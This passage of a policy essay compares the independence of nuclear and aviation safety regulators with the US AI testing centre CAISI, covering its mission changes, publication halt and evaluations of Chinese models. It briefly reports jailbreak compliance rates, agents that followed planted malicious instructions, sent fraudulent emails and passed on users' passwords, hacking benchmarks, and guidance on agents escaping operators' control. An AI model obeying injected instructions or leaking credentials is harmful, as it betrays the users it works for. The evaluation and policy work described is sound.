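The advisers reached their own judgement, but the commissioners subordinated it to the programme. In the commissioners' defence, the AEC's own regulatory staff were more optimistic than the advisers, and the permit required the company to settle the doubts before it could operate the reactor. Years later, after the plant reached full power, 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies melted. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that no radiation escaped and that the accident did not seriously test the plant's other layers of protection. The advisers had good reason to be doubtful, though the accident was much less serious than people later imagined.

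The AEC also tried to keep the advisers' report private. It refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy, and offered one to its overseers in Congress only if they kept it confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson responded in 1957 with a law that gave the advisory committee a statutory basis, made its reports on licensing public and required hearings on every reactor. He attached these changes to a bill that promoted the industry by providing $500 million of government insurance for each reactor, on top of the $60 million available privately. The AEC disliked the changes but accepted them because it badly wanted the bill.

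Anderson's staff also considered splitting the AEC in two. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit enough qualified people.

### How the AEC lost its credibility

The 1957 law made the advisers' reports public, but it didn't stop the AEC from hiding its own research. A reactor's core can melt if it loses its cooling water, so plants have an emergency system that pumps in more. In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers tested such a system on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long (a real one was 144 inches). Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of that water ran out through the break that had let out the original water.

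The test showed that the AEC's methods for predicting how emergency systems would behave were unreliable, though it didn't show that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in size and design. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and its congressional overseers. At the time, its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the fast breeder reactor, and utilities wanted licences faster. The AEC had also taken money from safety research on existing reactors and spent it on breeders.

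Public hearings on emergency reactor cooling took 135 days over a year and a half, and revealed that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own experts disagreed about its new rules. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told the industry that the AEC would now be a referee and would no longer fight the industry's political battles. But the AEC was still developing reactors, and many critics didn't believe it could also regulate them.

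The industry was also unhappy with the AEC. During the 1960s the agency's licensing and inspection work grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The AEC's two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over weapons and reactor development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety.

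Critics of nuclear power wanted a stricter regulator and its supporters wanted a faster one, so both could vote for the law that separated safety from promotion. Separation seems easiest when the promoters are also dissatisfied with the existing agency.

### Whether the nuclear split held

Walker and Wellock judge that it was harder for officials with other priorities to override the NRC's safety decisions than it had been to override the AEC regulatory staff's. But the new agency inherited the AEC's people and habits. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but some 144,000 people left the area. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the AEC's "promotional philosophy" survived in key NRC offices.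 Investigators also learned that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the warning.

The NRC became much stricter. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, opened an office to study operating data, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. The companies complained that inspectors were enforcing trivial rules and punishing people who argued. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on the most serious risks. Two years later the agency had a new system that graded problems by their importance to safety. The industry praised the system, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had criticised the AEC for years. Domenici's threat seems to have hastened a sensible reform, but a senator could use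 the same threat to push for a harmful one.

Promotion has recently returned to the NRC's work. In 2024 Congress required it to adopt a mission statement committing it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy, and the statement it adopted in January 2025 includes "enabling" the technology. That May, President Trump gave the NRC 18 months for a "wholesale revision" of its rules, as part of a set of orders meant to make the United States the world leader in nuclear technology. He also fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. Another order gave the White House the power to review the NRC's rules, so the NRC can no longer show the public a draft before it formally proposes a rule. The Department of Energy and the Pentagon are sponsoring demonstration reactors on their own sites before the NRC reviews them, although companies will still need an NRC licence to sell the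 designs commercially.

Longstreth and colleagues want more reactors and support many of these changes. They note that the NRC finished its technical review of a new reactor designed by TerraPower in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. But they warn that the NRC must remain visibly independent, because its reputation reassures Americans and helps American companies sell reactors abroad. Faster reviews don't show whether the NRC is still independent, since it could have sped up by being better run or by being more obliging. To judge its independence, one would have to see how it handles a design that the president wants but its own engineers think is unsafe. The legal separation of safety from promotion has lasted more than fifty years, but the people who run the NRC seem easier to overrule than they did in 2024.

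### Operators who inspect each other

Three Mile Island also frightened the companies that owned other plants, because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. As one executive told Claims Journal (2010), "we sink or swim together". In 1979 the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. The political scientist Rees gives a book-length account of their response in *Hostages of Each Other*.

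INPO gives every plant one of four grades, and the grade affects its insurance premium. If a company is slow to fix a problem, INPO takes the matter to the chief executives of all the other companies. INPO's head, quoted in the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, said that in the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 percent of what it could have and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 those figures were 91 percent and zero. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC was changing its methods over the same years and owners had a commercial reason to improve, since plants that shut down less often earn more.

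Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the things that hold companies to account, alongside blunt language and pressure from the rest of the industry. Confidentiality is nearly the opposite of Senator Anderson's remedy in 1957. Engineers may admit more to colleagues who won't publish it, but then the public has to trust that somebody will act. In the American nuclear industry, the NRC can act if INPO's members don't. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the presidential Oil Spill Commission looked at how the offshore oil industry might regulate itself. Its *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that oil companies would not reduce their risks enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough either.

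INPO would be harder to copy in AI. Most American utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by telling another utility how to maintain a pump. AI companies sell to the same customers and poach each other's staff. They might share ways to detect people who ask for help with weapons, but they would be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers see how they train a model.

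The Chernobyl accident of 1986 persuaded nuclear operators in other countries that they shared the same problem. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on May 15, 1989, before the Cold War had ended. Within two years, staff from every Soviet nuclear plant had visited plants in the West, and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant. By WANO's own account, its first peer review took place at Paks in Hungary in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Operators thus began by exchanging visits and experience across the Cold War divide, and the more searching inspections came after the rivalry had eased. It took until the end of 2009 for every commercial plant in the world to be reviewed at least once.

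WANO is not a regulator and, as the IAEA's *Operators* notes, has no direct association with governments. This probably made it easier for Soviet engineers to discuss their faults with Americans, but it also leaves WANO with weaker sanctions than INPO. When a tsunami overwhelmed the defences at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, WANO's reviews still covered how people ran a plant but not the plant's design or location. WANO denied that it had failed but acknowledged "gaps". Its members then agreed to hold reviews every four years, give some attention to design, and nearly triple the staff.

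The operators did all this without a world authority to compel them, which counts against the fourth premise of the race argument. But their governments gave up very little. As with the idea of locks on nuclear weapons, each side was safer if the other side's equipment worked properly, and a better-run power station didn't give anyone a military lead.

### Aviation's investigator and its regulator

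In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and regulates airlines. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, which the FAA is free to reject. The Board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, so its investigators might have to criticise their own department. Congress passed a law in 1974 that made the Board fully independent the next year.

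An older case shows how little a recommendation can achieve by itself. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew open over Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The Board correctly identified the problem and published recommendations to change the door, but it couldn't enforce them. The head of the FAA settled for an informal understanding with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the same type of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

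Similarly, Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation, which the UN's aviation agency ICAO maintains, states that the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots and mechanics have more reason to be honest with investigators who aren't preparing a case against them, though prosecutors in many countries run their own inquiries at the same time. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. After a crash in Indonesia, Indonesian investigators can therefore publish findings about an American-built aircraft that neither its manufacturer nor the American government would have chosen to publish.

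For nearly four decades, the FAA had a dual mandate to promote civil aviation and regulate it. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* traces this to a 1958 law. In May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing 110 people. The National Transportation Safety Board had asked for smoke detectors in such holds after a fire in 1988, but the FAA had refused because of the cost. Congress changed the mandate that October. One senator complained in the Congressional Record that the old law had told the FAA to promote air commerce "but keep an eye on safety as well".

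The change was smaller than it sounds. Under the law, the FAA still had to "encourage" aviation, and the legislators who settled the final text said they didn't mean to change the agency's organisation or functions. They were mainly worried about how the dual mandate looked to the public. The FAA ordered smoke detectors for the holds in 1998, but after such a crash it might well have done so under the old wording.

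### The Boeing 737 MAX

By the time Boeing designed the 737 MAX, American aviation had an independent investigator and a regulator whose first duty was safety. Boeing was in a hurry because its European rival, Airbus, was selling large numbers of a more efficient airliner. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without putting their pilots through expensive simulator training.

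The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could set it off. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and important FAA staff didn't learn of the change. Regulators have delegated some certification work for decades because they could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. The FAA had delegated much of this work to Boeing employees, whom Boeing selected and managed, so they were checking their own company's work under its deadlines.

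A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Europe and many other countries followed before the United States did.

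China's decision by itself is weak evidence that its regulator put safety first. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing its own airliner, so grounding a Boeing could help it in both. The decisions of American allies are stronger evidence, because most of them had no such rivalry with Boeing. Their regulators had usually accepted the FAA's certificates with limited checks. After the grounding, the European regulator insisted on its own review of the MAX and allowed it to fly again two months after the FAA did. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the employees it delegates to and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with them.

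### Six candidate conditions

The two industries suggest six things that help a safety body to reach, publish or enforce an unwelcome judgement.

1. **A mandate in statute.** The AEC split supports this best, because after 1975 the NRC's commissioners no longer had a reactor programme of their own to protect. The 1996 aviation law shows that new wording may change little, and Congress can rewrite a mandate, as it did for the NRC in 2024.
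2. **Its own budget and technical staff.** The 737 MAX shows what happens when a regulator depends on a manufacturer's engineers. The NRC's experience in 1998 shows the danger of depending on a legislature's goodwill. Since 1990 the NRC has had to raise most of its budget from fees on the industry, but this didn't protect it, because Congress still decides how much it may spend.
3. **The right to publish.** The reactor advisers gained it in 1957 and the aviation investigators have it today. INPO is the exception, since it gets results partly by keeping its grades private, with a public regulator behind it.
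4. **Visible accidents.** Three Mile Island and ValuJet prompted reforms that experts had failed to get by argument. No legislator can create this condition on purpose, though a law that requires companies to report near misses is a partial substitute.
5. **An industry that suffers from any member's failure.** INPO and WANO both depend on it. It gives careful companies a reason to put pressure on careless ones.
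6. **Recognition abroad.** If other countries rely on a regulator's certificates, its government loses something by corrupting it. The MAX groundings are the clearest evidence, and Longstreth and colleagues make the same argument about the NRC's reputation.

A legislature can provide the first three. The others are mostly facts about the industry and its customers, and they give politicians a reason to keep the first three in place. The list comes from a handful of cases, nearly all of them American. Nobody knows what would have happened if Congress had not split up the AEC, and reactors might have become safer after Three Mile Island anyway.

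### How far the comparison applies to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found the ones about domestic safety regulation quite optimistic. Several recommend a single outside body to oversee developers, and one proposes requiring developers to prove that their risks are below a set limit before they proceed. Hatz also lists the usual objections to the analogy: AI is software, it changes faster than reactors did, private companies control it, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. She replies that an analogy can be useful even where it breaks down, because it can show what to avoid. The AEC seems more useful as an example of what to avoid than the NRC does as a model to copy.

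One objection is that nuclear power and aviation were mature by the time Congress separated safety from promotion. Schlesinger made a similar argument in 1971 when he defended the AEC's earlier promotional role as a way to get the industry started. But the AEC overrode its advisers in 1956 because the technology was new and it wanted progress, so newness is a poor reason to leave both jobs with one agency. The staffing problem that worried Anderson's aides is a more serious objection because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. A new AI regulator, such as the review agency proposed in the United States, could become as dependent on developers as the FAA was on Boeing.

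A bigger difference is that AI failures can be harder to see than plane crashes. An AI model that gives slightly worse medical advice to a million people may leave nothing recognizable as an accident. The AEC's emergency cooling tests are a closer parallel, because the only sign of trouble was a bad laboratory result, and the people who had it wanted to keep it quiet. If most AI failures are of this kind, the right to publish matters more for AI than for aircraft, since there may be no crash to make the problem public.

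The hardest objection to answer is that these regulators don't oversee military technology. The NRC doesn't regulate nuclear weapons or the Navy's reactors, and the FAA doesn't decide whether a fighter jet is fit to fly. When Congress broke up the AEC, it gave responsibility for nuclear weapons to the same agency that promoted reactors. It created an independent regulator only for civilian nuclear technology, where delays would give the Soviet Union the least military advantage.

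A government could try the same division for AI, with an independent regulator for commercial models and a defence ministry that makes its own decisions. But hospitals and armies can use the same model, so the ministry could immediately start using a model that the regulator was keeping out of hospitals until its faults were fixed.

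## Government evaluators and whom they serve

The United States has no AI regulator that could keep a faulty model out of hospitals, let alone the army. The closest equivalent is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which examines many of the models that hospitals and the army would use but can't block their release. During 2025 and 2026, political officials changed its mission, its director and what it could publish. Its history is therefore a good guide to how much independence a testing body has when only its superiors' goodwill protects it.

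### What happens in an evaluation

A government needs access to a model to evaluate it. If the developer has published the weights, CAISI can download them and run the model on its own servers. Otherwise it needs the developer's consent. Five developers had agreed by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier agreements, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones. The agreements allow tests before and after a model's release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

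Developers often give evaluators versions with weaker safeguards or none, because when a model refuses to write an attack program, the evaluator can't tell whether it also lacks the skill, and an attacker might find a way past the refusal. Most commercial models are trained to refuse some requests, and the company also runs separate filters around them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese model with American ones, CAISI tested the American models' abilities with the filters off and the trained refusals still in place. It tested safeguards with the filters on, as ordinary customers get them. The ability scores therefore indicate roughly what someone could do after getting past the filters.

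CAISI concentrates on the risks of hacking and of help with biological or chemical weapons. One of its hacking tests, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Evaluators give the model a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the number of milestones it reaches out of 16, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a second test, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking in takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, so success there means that a model can attack a small, badly protected company, but perhaps not a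 better-defended target such as a bank.

Evaluators can miss faults that their tests don't cover. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press (in a story América TeVé carried in Spanish) that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way. The hypothetical hospital model would pass such a test, because the network kept running while the monitoring software was off.

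Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and some tests happen in classified settings. The developer presumably learns of serious faults, since otherwise nobody could fix them, but the public learns only what CAISI publishes. The federal road safety agency, by contrast, crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then sets national standards, as the Associated Press points out. CAISI can run tests, but it cannot set a binding standard or hold back a model that does badly.

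### A new mission

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it on June 3, 2025, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists its new tasks. Some are ordinary safety work. CAISI is to write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also to assess "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition, protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

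Carvao (2025) read the renaming as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness, but MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the core mission had continued under a new name. Each is right about part of the list. Testing continued, and the agreements with companies later multiplied. But the new tasks resemble the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the same body now examines American models and defends their makers' interests abroad. If a European regulator demanded that the company retrain the hospital model before selling it in Europe, CAISI might hold the test results that justified the demand. It would also have to argue against the demand if Washington thought it burdensome.

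### Three directors and an order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but changed its mind within days. Accounts of the reason differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's version, which is that Burns was still going through the hiring process when it settled on Chris Fall. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. An agency can manage the conflict of interest that comes with testing a former employer's models by keeping the person away from those tests. None of these accounts mentions any doubt about Burns's competence.

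Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

A more important change came in June, between the two departures, when administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's new executive order on AI and security. CAISI could keep testing. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The White House had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft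 and xAI. A June national security memo named the security officials responsible for AI threats and left CAISI out.

Cairncross and his allies wanted security agencies to have more say in testing, and some colleagues complained that the executive order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. This looks more like a dispute over jurisdiction and secrecy than a decision that safety was slowing America down. David Sacks, the venture capitalist and adviser who did worry about speed, warned against overzealous testing whoever ran it. So the order isn't a clear case of competition overruling safety, although it removed CAISI's main way to publish a judgement that the White House disliked.

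Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, quotes critics who feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but it doesn't include an example of an altered finding. Informal reporting is itself a problem, though, because a written instruction to change a report might reach Congress or a court, while a remark in a meeting probably won't. If evaluators soften their conclusions after such a remark, there is no record of the conflict.

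The centre still publishes some work under its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control, written with the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The same month the data company Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with the centre, made up of 600 questions whose answers could help with either legitimate chemistry or poisoning. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a possible misuse, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. On November 24 NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),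 inviting comments on draft guidance about "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.

This is useful safety work, and some of it concerns AI systems that act against instructions, which is a danger with or without a foreign adversary. But the work is mostly about methods, so a hospital that reads all of it will learn more about how to test a model but little about the results of the government's own tests of a particular American model.

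### Five reports on Chinese models

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. It published evaluations of several DeepSeek models in September 2025, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Two more came out after the June order. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), on July 8 and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 followed on July 23. It isn't clear whether officials exempted Chinese models from the halt or approved these two reports individually.

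| Published | Model | Compared with American models | Best result for the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks | None in the main findings, though downloads had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below the older GPT-5 and Opus 4 on software and hacking by agents | Beat GPT-5 on a mathematics test, 93.1 to 91.8 |
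| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | Cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 tests |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with models four months older in hacking and six months older overall | Resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of 32 in the company network on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts |

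The technical work seems careful. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine tests in five fields and committed to them before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop tests on which the Chinese model did well. Two were private, which matters because a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was roughly level with American models two months old, while on CAISI's it was level with one eight months old. CAISI also reran one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result, so CAISI is unlikely to have set the model up badly.

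CAISI combines the tests using a method from school examinations. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into points, where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. With that 460-point gap, on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has odds of 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93 percent chance.

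This score counts each field equally, so it is a sensible way to judge which models are ahead. It is a poor measure of danger, because a model could be mediocre at mathematics and still excellent at breaking into computers. GLM-5.2 is a mild example, since its hacking ability was closer to the frontier than its overall ability.

CAISI's politics are easier to see in its first DeepSeek report than in the later ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The security findings were still serious. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times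 more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In tests, these agents sent fraudulent emails and passed on users' passwords.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions on the same subject, and the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Buyers might well want to know this, but the test covers only one government's talking points, so it can't show whether American models repeat Washington's. It also has little to do with preventing serious harm.

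### The same tests, but not the same publicity

American models took many of the same tests as points of comparison, and their scores are awkward for anyone who treats these reports as safety warnings about China. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 got 21 percent of the possible milestones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got 38, GPT-5.5 got 41 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview got 57. Kimi K3 got 32 percent in the later joint report, which gives GLM-5.2 24 percent rather than 21, so differences of a few points shouldn't count for much. But the larger gap is real. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

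This puts America well ahead in the race, but it also means that the best hacking tools are American and that the public depends on the filters around them. The filters do make a difference. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks that required it to build an attack, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2, users can also remove its refusals altogether.

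The safeguard comparison is slightly unequal because CAISI tested the American models through the companies' own services, with filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers, without any filters their developers might add. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the developers' own services might have given different results. Its method is reasonable for an open model, since criminals can also run it without filters, but the results are less informative for a business that buys access directly from Z.ai.

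CAISI's publications were much more skewed toward Chinese models than its tests were. NIST's list of the centre's news includes two pre-deployment tests that it ran with its British counterpart while it was still called the Safety Institute, one of an Anthropic model and one of an OpenAI model. The model reports listed since the renaming are about DeepSeek. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published three reports devoted to Chinese models, but it kept its results for unreleased American models largely private. President Trump's *AI Action Plan* orders it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, so this focus was not entirely the staff's choice.

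Part of this has an innocent explanation. CAISI can test a model it has downloaded without anyone's permission, but an American company that disliked a public report could stop lending CAISI its unreleased models. Publishing reports on Chinese models doesn't put that access at risk. A testing body that cared only about safety might therefore make the same choice for a while, especially if companies fixed the faults it reported privately. Outsiders can't check whether companies do fix them, because CAISI doesn't publish how many faults it found or how many remain.

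The need to keep hacking capabilities secret is a weaker excuse for stopping the public reports. In July, a month after officials stopped them, CAISI published how well Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could build attacks, in a report comparing them with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. If those results were safe to publish, it is hard to see why a similar report about the American models themselves would be too dangerous.

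### Whether the risks are real

One could conclude that CAISI's evaluations serve national competition. Its mission includes promoting American standards, and its superiors and Congress use its findings, the former to discourage people from buying Chinese AI. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report cites NIST's finding that Zhipu's newest model was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, and its first set of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

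But a finding can be useful in a rivalry and still be true. In August Z.ai itself delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its controls. Such a warning could also serve as advertising, but the company had a commercial reason to play down faults in its safeguards and no reason to help Lutnick.

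Britain's AISI reached a similar conclusion about the earlier model, GLM-5.2, which performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. That put it about four months behind the closed frontier on those tasks, and it was up to seven months behind on other work. The House committees also cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees have an obvious interest in citing those reports, but the institutions would have had the same security problem even if China and the United States were not rivals.

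The numbers are probably right, but the choice of which ones to publish still favours the United States. A reader who learns only about faults in Chinese models may buy an American model with a fault that CAISI knows about. Selective publication can seriously mislead readers in this way even when every evaluator works honestly.

The reports also contain evidence that a cautious official could use. By CAISI's figures, Chinese models are further behind than Mahmood's three months, from four months for GLM-5.2's hacking to eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro overall. Retraining the hospital model for ten weeks would use up less than a third of an eight-month lead, but more than half of a four-month one. CAISI compared the Chinese models with publicly released American ones, so the best unreleased American models may have a longer lead. But the House committees say that China is no longer safely six months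 behind in cybersecurity, and they base this partly on a model newer than any in the table.

### Mandate, money, staff and publication

CAISI is weak on most of the conditions that helped nuclear and aviation regulators reach unwelcome judgements. Its mandate is the easiest to change. Lutnick rewrote it with an announcement, whereas the nuclear reforms took acts of Congress. A future secretary could restore the old mission just as quickly, but safety would still depend on who held the job.

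CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press, although American companies build more of the models that both institutes test. With a budget this small, staff must leave some models or some risks untested. Political officials can influence the results through that choice without changing any report, though the small budget doesn't prove that anyone has interfered with CAISI's findings.

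CAISI's best feature is its technical staff. They have built their own private tests of software engineering and of resistance to hijacking, and they can set up a large Chinese model without its developer's help. In this respect CAISI is better placed than the FAA was with the 737 MAX. But it relies on companies for access to closed models, and it has lost two directors and other staff. People who could earn much more at a developer may not stay long in an office whose future is uncertain.

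CAISI used to do fairly well on publication, but this is now the condition on which it has lost the most ground. Its right to publish rested only on custom, so an instruction was enough to suspend it. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He points out that under the new executive order, the director of the NSA decides when developers and researchers may see the classified assessments. By September, the White House had also still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

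Budd's request shows how competition can help safety work, and the limits of that help. His argument about Chinese platforms is likely to persuade an administration that wants to win, but it supports publishing about DeepSeek much more than about OpenAI. The July reports on Chinese models would satisfy that half of the letter. He also argues that open research helps everyone who tests AI. This applies equally to American models, but the request has had little visible effect on publishing about them.

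OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI too. In June it proposed giving the centre more money and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI's support is understandable, because CAISI can't block its products, already knows its engineers and is officially the industry's main point of contact in the government. Security agencies with classified tests might be slower and harder to argue with. The support shows that the centre was useful to developers, but it could be useful to them and still be lenient. Even so, it is better for the industry to value outside testing than to fight it.

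Some people welcome CAISI's move towards the White House for a reason similar to Clausewitz's for giving the military commander a seat in the cabinet. The president has paid little attention to AI safety officials, and working closer to him might bring them prominence and money. The centre has only $10 million to spend and could use both. An evaluator who can reach the president's chief of staff may also get a dangerous fault fixed in a day, while a published report would take weeks to have any effect.

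However, the declared aim of the people around that table is to keep America ahead in AI. In October, President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI and ensure that America continues to lead the world in it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. These officials should be quick to hear a warning that helps America lead, but they might reject a warning that an American model needs ten more weeks, because they have promised to keep the country in front. If they did, the evaluators would need some way to tell people outside the group.

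The British institute's main advantages over CAISI are more money and more freedom to publish about American models by name. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, it wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. But like CAISI, it needs developers' consent to test closed models, and British ministers narrowed its remit when they renamed it. Britain also has less to lose than the United States from being frank about American models. If a report finds that Mythos Preview is dangerous, British ministers have a security problem, but American officials also have to consider the effect on a national champion and its sales.

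## Release standards that companies set for themselves

When a test by CAISI or its British counterpart finds a problem, the developer decides what to do. The largest developers have written and published rules for these decisions, usually called safety frameworks. The frameworks go further than California's disclosure law because they tie specific safeguards to specific dangers, but the companies can change them.

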